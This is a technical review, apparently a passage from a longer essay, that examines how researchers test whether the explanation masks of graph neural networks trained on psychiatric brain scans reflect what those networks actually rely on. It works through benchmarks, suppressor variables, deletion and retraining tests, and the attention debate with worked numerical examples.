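The difficulty depends on the number of clusters. Viswanath and colleagues state that they used 60 for all datasets, which would mean an average of 2.5 nodes per cluster here. To select a ring, the network would then have to open about 20 of the 60 gates, which it could not do by luck. If they used only three clusters for the artificial graphs, clustering alone could separate the three rings, and a random choice among them would be right one time in three.

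The informative nodes also form a natural group in all three graphs, but there is no reason to expect the brain regions affected by a disorder to do so. A harder test would scatter the informative nodes across the clusters.

Effects in psychiatry are also weak. The largest connectivity difference in the ENIGMA-OCD mega-analysis was 0.27 standard deviations. With SlepNet's 23 patients and 28 controls, a difference of that size would give a t value of about 1 on average. Among 60 independent clusters with no real difference, the largest t value would typically be about 2.6, so at least one of them would usually score higher than a cluster with a real difference.

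The artificial graphs leave out other difficulties of real data. Signals from real brain regions are correlated, and head motion or medication can differ between the groups. Patients with the same diagnosis may have different affected regions, whereas each artificial graph has one informative set.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Computer scientists have long tested explanations of graph networks by putting a known answer into the data. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) describes a popular task in which a program attaches a small shape, or motif, to a random graph. The motif is either a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes. The network has to tell which motif is present, and a good explanation should highlight it.

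GraphXAI, a 2023 benchmark, made such tests easier to set up. It finds known structures in real molecules, and its generator, ShapeGGen, produces artificial graphs. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) used ShapeGGen to make the motifs for its tests.

Researchers often score the match with the AUC. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), for example, ranks all nodes by importance and calculates how well the ranking separates the motif from the other nodes. Even when the AUC is high, the top-ranked regions can be the wrong ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 regions are affected, and each outranks 95% of the unaffected ones. The AUC is 0.95, but about five unaffected regions still rank above the affected ones, so a picture of the top five could be entirely wrong.

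Recent results are mixed even on these simple tasks. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested methods that search for small changes to a graph that would alter the prediction. When the task was to classify individual nodes, the changes these methods found were only moderately close to the planted motif. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, score how well explanations match familiar shapes separately from their fidelity to the model. On the house-or-ring task, their explanations scored at or near zero for matching shapes when limited to six or eight edges, even though six edges are enough for a house.

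An explanation can match the known answer poorly and still be correct, because the network may solve the task in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a house has six edges and a ring of five nodes has five. If the random graphs are otherwise the same size, a network can identify the shape by counting all the edges. A faithful explanation would then highlight the whole graph and get a low score, while one that highlighted only the house would get a perfect score but misrepresent the network.

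*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* includes a task that blocks some of these shortcuts. Every graph contains two identical houses, and the label depends on whether they are near or far apart. The network can't infer the label from the size of the graph or the number of nodes, so it has to use the path between the houses.

A task can also have several correct answers. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted four kinds of signal in artificial biological networks: a single active node, a hub that drives its neighbours, a group of nodes that rises as a whole, and a cascade. The trained graph neural networks all had perfect test accuracy, so the paper attributes any differences in the results to the explanation methods. But perfect accuracy doesn't show that a graph neural network uses every planted node. If 20 nodes rise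 together, it may classify perfectly using only a few of them, and a faithful explanation would then leave out the rest.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) avoids this problem in an infection-spread task by testing only nodes with a single possible infection path. Correlated brain regions are unlikely to give a network only one set of evidence to use. The same paper also examines GNNExplainer, which removes evidence against a class along with irrelevant information. When there are only two classes, explaining the other class can recover that evidence. An explanation of only the label "patient" could therefore omit regions that the network uses as signs of health.

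### Simulations based on real brains

Netsim, a 2011 collection of simulated fMRI signals, resembles real brain scans much more closely. Its signals include noise and the delayed response of the blood. Researchers mainly use it to test whether a method can recover the connections between regions. *Investigation of large-scale extended Granger causality (lsXGC) on synthetic functional MRI data* (2022) did this for 50 simulated networks of 15 regions, and *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.96 across 27 of the simulations. Neither study involved a diagnosis. One could test a mask by weakening chosen connections in half of the simulated people, training a classifier to identify those people, and checking whether the mask highlights the weakened connections.

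*Disease Prediction based on Functional Connectomes* (2013) simulated patients and controls by drawing their connections from normal distributions, with means and variances taken from real resting scans. If each connection was drawn separately, the simulated data lack the correlations between connections that make real data difficult to analyze.

*Resting state fMRI functional connectivity-based classification using a convolutional neural network architecture* (2017) kept those correlations by starting with one healthy person's matrix for 499 regions. It replaced the rows and columns of one, five or ten regions with those of a patient with mild cognitive impairment, then made 75 noisy copies each of the original and altered matrices. The simulated patients therefore differ from one another only in the added noise. The correct answer would also be ambiguous for a GNN that uses these rows as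 node data, because replacing one region changes a number at each of the other 498 nodes, and the network could detect the change at any of them.

Siegel and colleagues ran a much larger test, using about 45,000 scans of brain anatomy. They left the scans unaltered and constructed the labels. For example, they trained a network to predict the volume of the caudate nucleus, corrected to be specific to the caudate. They also combined measures from several regions into "artificial diseases", so they knew exactly which regions should be highlighted.

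Two of the most widely used explanation methods failed. GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's internal layers, often missed the correct region. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs, highlighted large areas outside the correct region, often on both sides of the brain. On a real scan, someone could easily mistake this pattern for a widespread effect of a disorder. SmoothGrad, which averages a network's sensitivity to its inputs over several noisy copies of a scan, was consistently accurate.

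The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, where GradCAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues used convolutional networks, so their results do not show which GNN masks work. But they are a reason to doubt that a method which finds houses and rings will also find affected regions in a brain graph.

### A region that helps without differing

A classifier can use a normal region to cancel noise that the region shares with an abnormal one, as in the earlier example of head motion. A small dataset shows how much this can help. Region A contains a disease signal s, which is 1 in patients and 0 in controls, plus noise d. Region B contains only the same noise.

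| Person | Signal s | Noise d | Region A = s + d | Region B = d | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Control 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Control 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Region B has the same values in both groups. No cut-off on region A classifies more than three of the four people correctly, but a cut-off on A − B classifies all four correctly. In a large sample where the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the best accuracy would be about 57% with A alone, 50% with B alone, and 100% with A − B.

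The best classifier therefore gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. A mask that scores regions by the size of their weights will highlight both equally. The mask is faithful to the classifier, whose accuracy would drop to 57% without B, but it would be wrong to conclude that the disorder affects B. A graph network can easily learn this subtraction through message passing, since neighbouring regions are likely to share noise.

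Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same example with a heartbeat as the noise. They also construct a case where the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative channel. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true label from 0.83 to 0.92, although the suppressor is useless on its own.

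*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) questions whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a feature. If a person moves more, the noise in A and B rises by the same amount and A − B stays the same. The output therefore depends on the number recorded for B but not on the person's movement. The paper lists many popular methods that give suppressors some importance, including gradients, Shapley values and LRP. Showing only the highest-scoring features doesn't reliably fix this, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), because a suppressor can rank near the top.

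It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, took real recordings from electrodes in one epilepsy patient's brain, divided them into two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one condition. Their linear classifiers gave misleadingly high weights to channels without the added signal only when that signal was weak compared with the noise. Even then, these channels seldom ranked among the ten highest weights.

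This is reassuring for strong signals, but psychiatric differences are usually weak. fMRI data are also likely to be smoother across space than electrode recordings, so Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda recommend similar simulations for other kinds of scan. Researchers could randomly split healthy people's resting scans into two groups and add a weak signal to scattered regions in one group. The data would keep their real noise and correlations, and researchers would know which regions carried the added signal.

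Suppressors also complicate the large test on brain anatomy. Siegel and colleagues checked their planted answers by removing the target region from the scans, and accuracy fell to near zero. Accuracy would also fall if a network had been using other regions to subtract noise, because a suppressor is useless on its own. Some of the highlights they count as false might therefore be faithful. This was probably a minor issue, because SmoothGrad uses gradients, which respond to suppressors, and it still highlighted mainly the target.

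### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear classifiers in their 2013 paper. It converts the weights, which describe how to extract a signal from the data, into an activation pattern, which describes where that signal appears. If W contains the weights and ŝ is the classifier's output, the pattern is

P = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the regions and Σŝ that of the outputs. With a single output, each region's value is simply its covariance with the output, divided by the variance of the output.

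In the table, region A has a variance of 9.25, region B has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. Multiplying these by the weights gives 9.25 − 9 = 0.25 for A and 9 − 9 = 0 for B. Dividing both results by the variance of the output A − B, which is 0.25, gives a pattern of 1 for A and 0 for B, the suppressor.

The pattern is evidence about where the extracted signal appears, which is more relevant to how patients and controls differ. It is not a more faithful mask, because it assigns zero to a region that the classifier needs. In the simplest case, where the classifier is fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each region's covariance with the diagnosis. Researchers could get the same result without a classifier by comparing patients and controls one region at a time.

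Like a faithful mask, the pattern will highlight the effects of head motion if that is what the classifier detects.

A graph network is nonlinear and has no single set of weights to convert. One could calculate the covariance between each region and the network's output, but this can miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose people are patients if two regions are both high or both low, and controls if one is high and the other low. Each region then has the same average in both groups, so both covariances are zero, even though the two regions together determine the diagnosis.

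Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to solve this by explaining one case at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near that case with a linear one, then uses data from similar cases to convert that linear model's weights into a pattern.

They demonstrate this with three inputs: x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier uses the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the local weights are 1, 2 and 1, which makes x₃ look as important as x₁. However, the covariance of x₃ with the local output is the variance of d times (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero.

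This calculation uses covariances from the whole population. If the method uses only cases very close to the one it is explaining, those cases vary about equally in every direction, so the correlation from the shared noise fades and the pattern moves back towards the original weights. A wider neighbourhood keeps the correlation, but a linear approximation may fit poorly across it. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough representative data near each case, which is a serious obstacle with a few hundred scans and thousands of connections.

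### Testing explanations on suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced a benchmark of linear problems and found that many popular explanation methods did poorly. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the approach to nonlinear image problems. It counts a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the label or the designers built one in, so a mask loses points for correctly highlighting a suppressor that the network relies on. A good score is therefore evidence that a method can find real differences between groups, but not necessarily that it is faithful to the network.

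Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on this benchmark, whose images contain small block shapes on a noisy background. In one version, smoothing makes the noise around a shape correlate with the noise on it, so background pixels become suppressors. PatternLocal did much better than the other explanation methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate against a smoothed background, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they don't use the classifier.

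The filters had an advantage because the planted shapes had sharp edges. A second dataset contained brain images with artificial lesions that lack clear edges. In examples from that dataset, the filters failed, while PatternLocal's highlights matched the lesions better. SlepNet's clustering may have had a similar advantage on artificial graphs whose informative nodes formed tidy groups.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings using images for which they knew the correct answer. Researchers can't do this with psychiatric scans, so the explanations could be less accurate than in the benchmark.

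## Whether the model relies on the regions it highlights

Researchers test whether a trained network relies on a region by altering the region's data or the network itself and checking whether the predictions or the mask change.

| Test | Procedure | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the highlighted regions and run the same network again | The prediction needs them |
| Preservation | Keep only the highlighted regions and run the same network again | They are enough for the prediction |
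| Retraining | Remove the highlighted data and train a new network | They contain information about the diagnosis that the rest of the data lack |
| Random weights | Explain a copy of the network with random weights | The explanation depends on what the network learned |
| Random labels | Train on shuffled diagnoses and compare the explanations | The explanation depends on the link between scans and diagnoses |
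| Comparison of methods | Explain one network in several ways and score each explanation with the tests above | One method is more faithful than another by that test |

### Deleting and keeping regions

Deletion and preservation give a pair of scores called fidelity. Let f(G) be the probability that the network assigns to its original prediction when it receives the brain graph G. If S is the highlighted part of the graph and G∖S is the rest, then for N people

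Fidelity⁺ = (1/N) Σ [f(Gₙ) − f(Gₙ∖Sₙ)],

Fidelity⁻ = (1/N) Σ [f(Gₙ) − f(Sₙ)].

Fidelity⁺ is the drop in the average predicted probability when the highlighted regions are deleted, and it should be high if the model relies on them. Fidelity⁻ is the drop when only those regions are kept, and it should be close to zero if they are enough for the prediction. If the average probability is 0.80 for the full graphs, 0.55 without the highlighted regions and 0.75 with only those regions, Fidelity⁺ is 0.25 and Fidelity⁻ is 0.05. These scores need to be compared with those for randomly chosen regions. If deleting the same number of random regions also lowers the probability to 0.55, the highlighted regions matter no more to the prediction than random ones.

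*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) recommends a pair of tests like this for real data and links them to logical necessity and sufficiency. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines the two scores using their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An explanation that scores 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for necessity gets 0.18 overall. A mask that highlights the whole brain would score well on both, so comparisons are fair only between masks of similar size.

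The two tests can disagree about a region even when both are correct. For example, a network might predict "patient" if either region A or region B is abnormal. In a person with both abnormalities, deleting A doesn't change the prediction because B still triggers it, but A alone would also be enough to trigger it. Neighbouring brain regions often carry similar signals, so a test that deletes one region at a time will tend to underestimate how much the network relies on them.

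Some networks select the smallest part of the graph that still leads to the same prediction, and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that on some tasks such explanations have no faithfulness. This could happen with controls. If a network predicts "control" whenever it finds no abnormal connection, almost any single healthy region is enough for that prediction, and deleting the region does not change it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another, so a single fidelity score is not enough to show that a model relies on the regions it highlights.

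A deletion test can also score a region for a whole group. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes one for an autism classifier. The researchers blanked out one region in every scan and measured the gap between the predicted probabilities for autistic people and controls. They counted the region as important if the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount.

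The deletion test with the clearest comparison is in *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* (Kang, Elisabet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain with near-infrared light and trained a graph attention network to separate Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and healthy ageing. Deleting the 10% of connections with the highest attention lowered the macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives the three groups equal weight, by 0.231. Deleting the same number of random connections lowered it by 0.026 on average over 1,000 repeats. This is good evidence that the network relied on the connections it attended to, but much weaker evidence that those connections are a biomarker, because networks trained on different parts of the data mostly gave high attention to different connections.

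### Inputs that no brain would produce

A deletion test has to replace the deleted data with something, usually zero. But zero is itself a valid correlation. It means that two regions are unrelated, which may not be true of anyone in the dataset.

A connection between the left and right insula might have a strength between 0.58 and 0.62 in everyone. Suppose the network adds 5 × (0.6 − r) to each person's score, where r is the strength of the connection. This term ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 in real people, so it hardly affects any prediction. Setting r to zero raises the term to 3. A control with a score of −1, or a 27% probability of being a patient, would then have a score of about 2 and a probability of about 88%. The connection therefore gets a very high fidelity score, although the network barely uses it to tell real people apart.

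Deleting nodes and edges causes the same problem on a larger scale. *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025) warns that tests such as fidelity can change a graph so much that it no longer resembles the training data, and the network's output may then reflect how unusual the graph is. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, found signs of this when they blanked out parts of fMRI scans. Accuracy sometimes fell below chance, which losing information alone would not cause. They suggest that the network consistently mistook the altered scans for scans of a different mental state.

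The replacements for zero all have drawbacks. Using the average over all people works in the insula example because it adds nothing to the score, but it gives everyone the same value and can still create odd combinations with the rest of the scan. Shuffling a connection's values between people keeps each value realistic, but the resulting correlation matrix may be impossible. For example, if A correlates with B at 0.9 and B with C at 0.9, A and C cannot correlate at −0.9. Researchers could replace a region's whole signal with another person's, but two people's brain signals at rest are not synchronized. The region's correlations with the rest of the brain would therefore fall to about zero, the value researchers were trying to avoid.

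Researchers can also easily delete less than they intend. Blanking out region A's row in the three-region brain leaves A's correlation of 0.9 with B in B's row, and its correlation of 0.1 with C in C's row. With 116 regions, the other 115 rows each still contain a correlation with A.

### Retraining without the highlighted data

Training a new network on altered scans avoids testing a network on inputs unlike those it learned from. In the best-known version, remove and retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the features that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and the test data, train a new network, and measure how far accuracy falls. The method whose top features cause the largest drop when removed is judged the best.

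However, the result describes a new network, not the original. If regions A and B have identical signals and the original network used only A, a new network trained without A will use B and do equally well. A would then seem unimportant, even though the original network depended on it completely. A fall in accuracy is more informative. If the original network had ignored the deleted regions, a new one should be able to match it without them, apart from random variation in training.

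In *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used ROAR to compare seven explanation methods on data from 884 people in ABIDE. They used an autoencoder rather than a GNN; it compresses its input before classifying it. They found gradient-based methods the most reliable, especially integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to a feature as the feature moves from a neutral value to its real one. The explanations highlighted the calcarine sulcus and the cuneus, two visual areas at the back of the brain.

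Before training, Vidya and colleagues used another classifier to select 1,000 of the 6,670 connections. They reported an accuracy of 98.2%, far above the mean of 76.1% for autism in the review by Chan and colleagues. If the selection used the diagnoses of people who later served as test cases, that would explain much of the gap. ROAR cannot detect this problem, because it would favour the methods that best find the connections behind the inflated accuracy. Vidya and colleagues also take agreement with genetic and imaging studies as confirmation that the network captured real markers "rather than overfitting to dataset artifacts", but neither ROAR nor such agreement tests for artefacts in these scans.

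Qin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification*, trained a graph network on 533 people from one REST-meta-MDD site, then fine-tuned and tested it at another site with 148 people. They used Grad-CAM (the gradient method called GradCAM in the tests on brain anatomy) to find the 14 most important regions, then removed each region's signal in turn and retrained the network each time.

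| Removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 |
| Right hippocampus (ranked 1st) | 0.62 |
| Left hippocampus (2nd) | 0.63 |
| Left putamen (10th) | 0.66 |
| Right amygdala (12th) | 0.61 |
| Left amygdala (13th) | 0.66 |
| All 14 regions | 0.60 |

The results are much less clear than Qin and colleagues suggest by calling them "definitive evidence" that the highlighted regions drive the predictions. Removing the right amygdala alone reduced the model's performance nearly as much as removing all 14 regions, although that region ranked only 12th. The standard deviations range from 0.03 to 0.11, so most of the differences between regions could be noise.

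Qin and colleagues did not report removing regions that Grad-CAM had not highlighted, for comparison. Every removal lowered accuracy, but they had chosen the best value of one setting by trying several on this same pair of sites, so any change to the data might make the network slightly worse. If removing 14 random regions also gave an accuracy of about 0.60, the experiment would be no evidence that the network relies on the highlighted ones.

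### Retraining on the highlighted data alone

Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, trained a recurrent network, which processes a scan image by image, to recognise autism (569 people), schizophrenia (311) and Alzheimer's disease (372), each against controls. Each scan was represented by the signals of 53 brain networks over time. An explanation method scored every point in every signal for importance. They kept the 5% of points with the highest scores, set the rest to zero, calculated the correlations between the 53 signals, and trained a separate classifier, a support vector machine, on those correlations. For all three disorders, it did significantly better than the same classifier trained on a random 5% of points.

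The random 5% is a weak baseline, though. If each signal keeps a random 5% of its points, two signals both have data in only 0.25% of the images on average. In a scan of 200 images, that is half an image, which leaves almost no data for calculating a correlation. The highest-scoring points of schizophrenia and Alzheimer's patients tended to bunch together in time, so two signals overlap in many more images. Some of the advantage may come from this bunching alone. This matters less for autism, where the points were spread over the whole scan. A fairer comparison would shift each person's selection to a different time in the scan, which would keep the bunches but move them to arbitrary moments.

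The selection of points can also reveal the network's prediction to the second classifier. Rahman and colleagues scored each person's data by its contribution to the class the network had predicted for that person, including people in the test set. If the selected images tend to be early when the network predicts "patient" and late when it predicts "control", the second classifier can recover the prediction from the pattern of zeros. It would then be accurate even if the signal at those moments had nothing to do with the illness. Researchers could avoid this by applying one selection, learned from the training set, to everybody.

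### Randomising the weights or the labels

Randomisation tests detect explanations that depend too little on the network. Some methods mostly trace the strong features of the input, so their maps look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. Researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, generate a second map and compare it with the first. If the two are alike, the first map wasn't showing what the network had learned. If they differ, the method has met a minimum requirement, but its map may still be wrong.

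The second check uses shuffled labels, like the earlier test for matches with the literature, but needs no reference map. Thomas and colleagues trained their networks on such labels for 1,000 passes through the data, long enough to memorise many of them. In an experiment on pain and social rejection, the network reached 94.9% accuracy on its training scans but only 55.3% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. An explanation of this network should differ from that of a network that learned the real labels.

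The first check must be adapted for built-in masks. Randomising all the weights of SlepNet would also randomise its gates, so the mask would necessarily change. A better version would fix the gates at random values and train everything else. If the network were just as accurate, its accuracy would not depend on the learned gate values, and a picture of them would be hard to interpret.

### Comparing explanation methods on one network

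Different explanation methods can highlight different regions in the same trained network, as Chan and colleagues note. One study they cite for this, *GAT-LI* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2021), trained a graph attention network on 1,035 people from ABIDE, with an accuracy of 68.0%. *GAT-LI* compared GNNExplainer with two gradient-style methods by setting each method's top-ranked features to zero and measuring how much the network's performance fell. It fell most when GNNExplainer's features were removed.

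Each person's data formed a table of 110 × 110 correlations, or 12,100 features. In the part of the data used for this test, accuracy fell to 64.7% when GNNExplainer's top 605 features were removed and to 56.0% when the top 2,115 were removed. Even with 17% of the features gone, accuracy was still above the 51% that one would get by calling everybody a control. Because accuracy fell so slowly, the network evidently relies on a very large number of connections, and a picture of the top ten shows little of what it uses. Some of the slowness may be an artefact, because every connection appears twice in the table, and removing one entry leaves its duplicate unless GNNExplainer ranked both highly.

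Hu and colleagues then compared the top ten connections in autistic people and controls. Only three differed at p < 0.05, and none would remain significant after correction for ten tests. The connection between the right superior parietal lobule and the right frontal medial cortex had a p-value of 0.73. Hu and colleagues suggest the sample was too small to detect the other differences. It is also possible that the network uses these connections only in combination with others, or to cancel noise.

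The comparison may favour GNNExplainer, which learns a mask that scales features down towards zero, because the test scores methods by setting features to zero. The comparison also covers only one network and one dataset. Outside brain imaging, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Santin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 methods on eight types of graph network and six datasets.

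### The dispute over attention

Researchers had earlier raised the same doubts about attention weights in language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace (2019) studied networks that weight the words of a text before making a prediction. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. They argued that if a network gives the same answer when it attends to different words, it is misleading to present the original words as the reason for that answer.

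The effect is easy to reproduce in a brain graph. Suppose message passing has mixed the data of two neighbouring regions, A and B, so thoroughly that their values are 0.71 and 0.70. Attention weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B give a weighted sum of 0.709, and swapping the weights gives 0.701. The prediction hardly changes, but a picture of the attention would highlight B instead of A.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A trained network computes its attention from the input, so a set of weights that no network would produce is not a real alternative. They also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one. When they trained whole networks to predict the same answers with different attention,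 they could not make the attention differ as much. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model as a fixed guide. The original weights helped it more than the ones trained to differ, which suggests that the original weights contained information about the words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a simple baseline that gives every word the same weight. On some of the datasets, it was about as accurate as learned attention. There is little point in interpreting the learned weights when the network is about as accurate without them.

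More recent work treats attention as something to test case by case. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* includes attention in its case studies of whether popular explanation tools are faithful. The two graph attention studies above had different results, which suggests that one verdict is unlikely to fit every network. Hu and colleagues report that the attention in their autism network was similar across features, so it could not single out any of them. In the network that Kang and colleagues trained, the connections with the most attention were clearly important to the predictions.

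Averaging the attention heads, as Kang and colleagues did, can also mislead. If one head puts 0.8 of its attention on region A and 0.2 on region B, and another does the opposite, the average is 0.5 for each region. But if later layers ignore the second head, the prediction depends mainly on A. The average misses this because it weights both heads equally. Deleting one head at a time would show which heads matter.

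### Masks that multiply the input

A mask that multiplies the data seems safer than attention because it directly controls what the network receives. If a region's gate is exactly zero, it blocks all the data passing through it, and no later layer can restore that data. But the region can still influence the prediction in other ways, through its correlations in other regions' rows or through message passing that happened before the gate.

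A gate above zero comes with no such guarantee. Suppose the network multiplies the data of regions A and B by their gates, and a later layer multiplies the results by its own weights:

| Network | Gate of A | Later weight of A | Product | Gate of B | Later weight of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

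All three networks make identical predictions for every possible scan and rely equally on A and B. Yet one network's picture would show A as bright and B as dark, another's would show both as equally bright, and the third's would show B as bright and A as dark.

Training makes the extreme versions less likely. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 82 for the later weights in networks 1 and 3 but only 6.5 in network 2. Compensation is also harder in a graph network that applies the same later weights to every region. It is still possible because each region's correlation with itself is always 1 and sits in a different position in its row of correlations, which identifies the region. So larger gates may often go with more important regions, but someone has to check this for each trained network. If a later step rescales every region's data to the same spread, that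 tendency disappears, and gates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same effect.

SlepNet's gates are further removed from the data because they only shape the Slepian functions. These come from the eigenvectors of C = UᵀS_V U. If the gates simply take the place of the ones and zeros in S_V, multiplying every gate by a positive number c and adding a number d turns C into

cC + dI,

since UᵀU is the identity matrix I. This matrix has the same eigenvectors in the same order. Gates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 therefore produce exactly the same functions as gates of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the first brain would be almost black and the second almost white.

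Only the relative spacing of the gates affects the functions, so a gate of zero has no special effect unless the program also sets the functions to zero outside the selected area. The equal-weights baseline from the attention dispute would be useful for SlepNet too. With equal gates, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so no part of the brain is favoured. If that version classified OCD as accurately as the original, the model would not need the mask to reach that accuracy.

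### When built-in explanations fail

Many graph networks with built-in explanations have two parts: one selects part of the graph, and the other makes the prediction from that selection. This is meant to guarantee that the explanation is faithful, since the second part appears to use nothing else. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several such networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) examined two of them, ProtGNN and PGIB, which learn typical patterns for each class. Neither gave faithful explanations of a class as a whole. If the networks relied on these patterns, removing them should have changed the predictions substantially, but it did not.

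A more serious failure is that many of these networks can predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their predictions, as Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*.

A brain classifier could use its explanation as a code for the diagnosis. Its first part works out the diagnosis from the whole scan, then highlights the left occipital pole in patients and the right occipital pole in controls. The second part can predict the diagnosis from which side it receives. The network could be highly accurate and highlight the left occipital pole in every patient, even if the real evidence came from the frontal lobe or from head motion. A preservation test on the second part would give a perfect score, because the highlighted region is enough for that part to make its prediction.

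According to Azzolin and colleagues, most measures of faithfulness can miss such explanations, but a new measure they propose reliably marks them as unfaithful. Someone can plant these explanations to hide that a network uses sensitive information, but they can also arise in ordinary training.

If a network chooses a different mask for each person, that choice can encode the diagnosis. This cannot happen with a single mask for everybody, as in IBGNN or SlepNet's printed formula, but such a mask can still misrepresent which regions the network relies on, because the network's other weights can compensate for it.

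### What agreement with neuroscience says about faithfulness

Thomas and colleagues measured both faithfulness and agreement with known brain activity in the same experiment. They used fMRI scans of healthy people performing tasks, because neuroscientists have a fairly good idea of which brain regions these tasks activate. In one dataset, 44 people moved their hands, feet or tongue. In another, 44 people looked at faces, places, tools or body parts, and in a third, 58 people experienced pain or social rejection. Convolutional networks learned to identify the task from the scan, with average accuracies of 96.2%, 77.8% and 89.3% respectively.

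They explained each network with nine methods. To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, up to half the brain, and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. To measure agreement, they compared the maps with an ordinary voxel-by-voxel analysis of the same scans and with a NeuroQuery summary of published findings. They also ran both randomisation tests.

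| Method | Agreed well with known activity | Faithful by deletion | Sensitive to labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLift, integrated gradients, LRP, input × gradient | No | Yes | No |

The entries are relative, so "no" means that a method did worse than others. No method did well on both faithfulness and agreement with known activity.

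Thomas and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A task activates large clusters of voxels with similar signals, and a network needs only some of them. A faithful map shows the voxels the network uses, while a conventional analysis shows all the voxels that respond to the task. When people looked at faces, for example, nearly all the methods highlighted the fusiform face area. The conventional analysis also found activity in the superior temporal gyrus and parts of the precuneus, but these regions appeared mainly on the less faithful maps.

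Part of the contrast may come from the deletion test. Setting a voxel to zero removes its whole contribution, which in a linear network is its weight times its value. Input × gradient calculates this product, and integrated gradients used zero as one of its two reference points. The plain gradient measures only the weight. A voxel with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.1 has a larger gradient than one with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 2, but setting it to zero changes the output by 0.1 instead of 1. The gradient methods may therefore be reasonably faithful about small changes and still score worse on a test that makes large ones. The experiment also used healthy people and convolutional networks, so the size of the trade-off for psychiatric diagnoses and graph networks is unknown.

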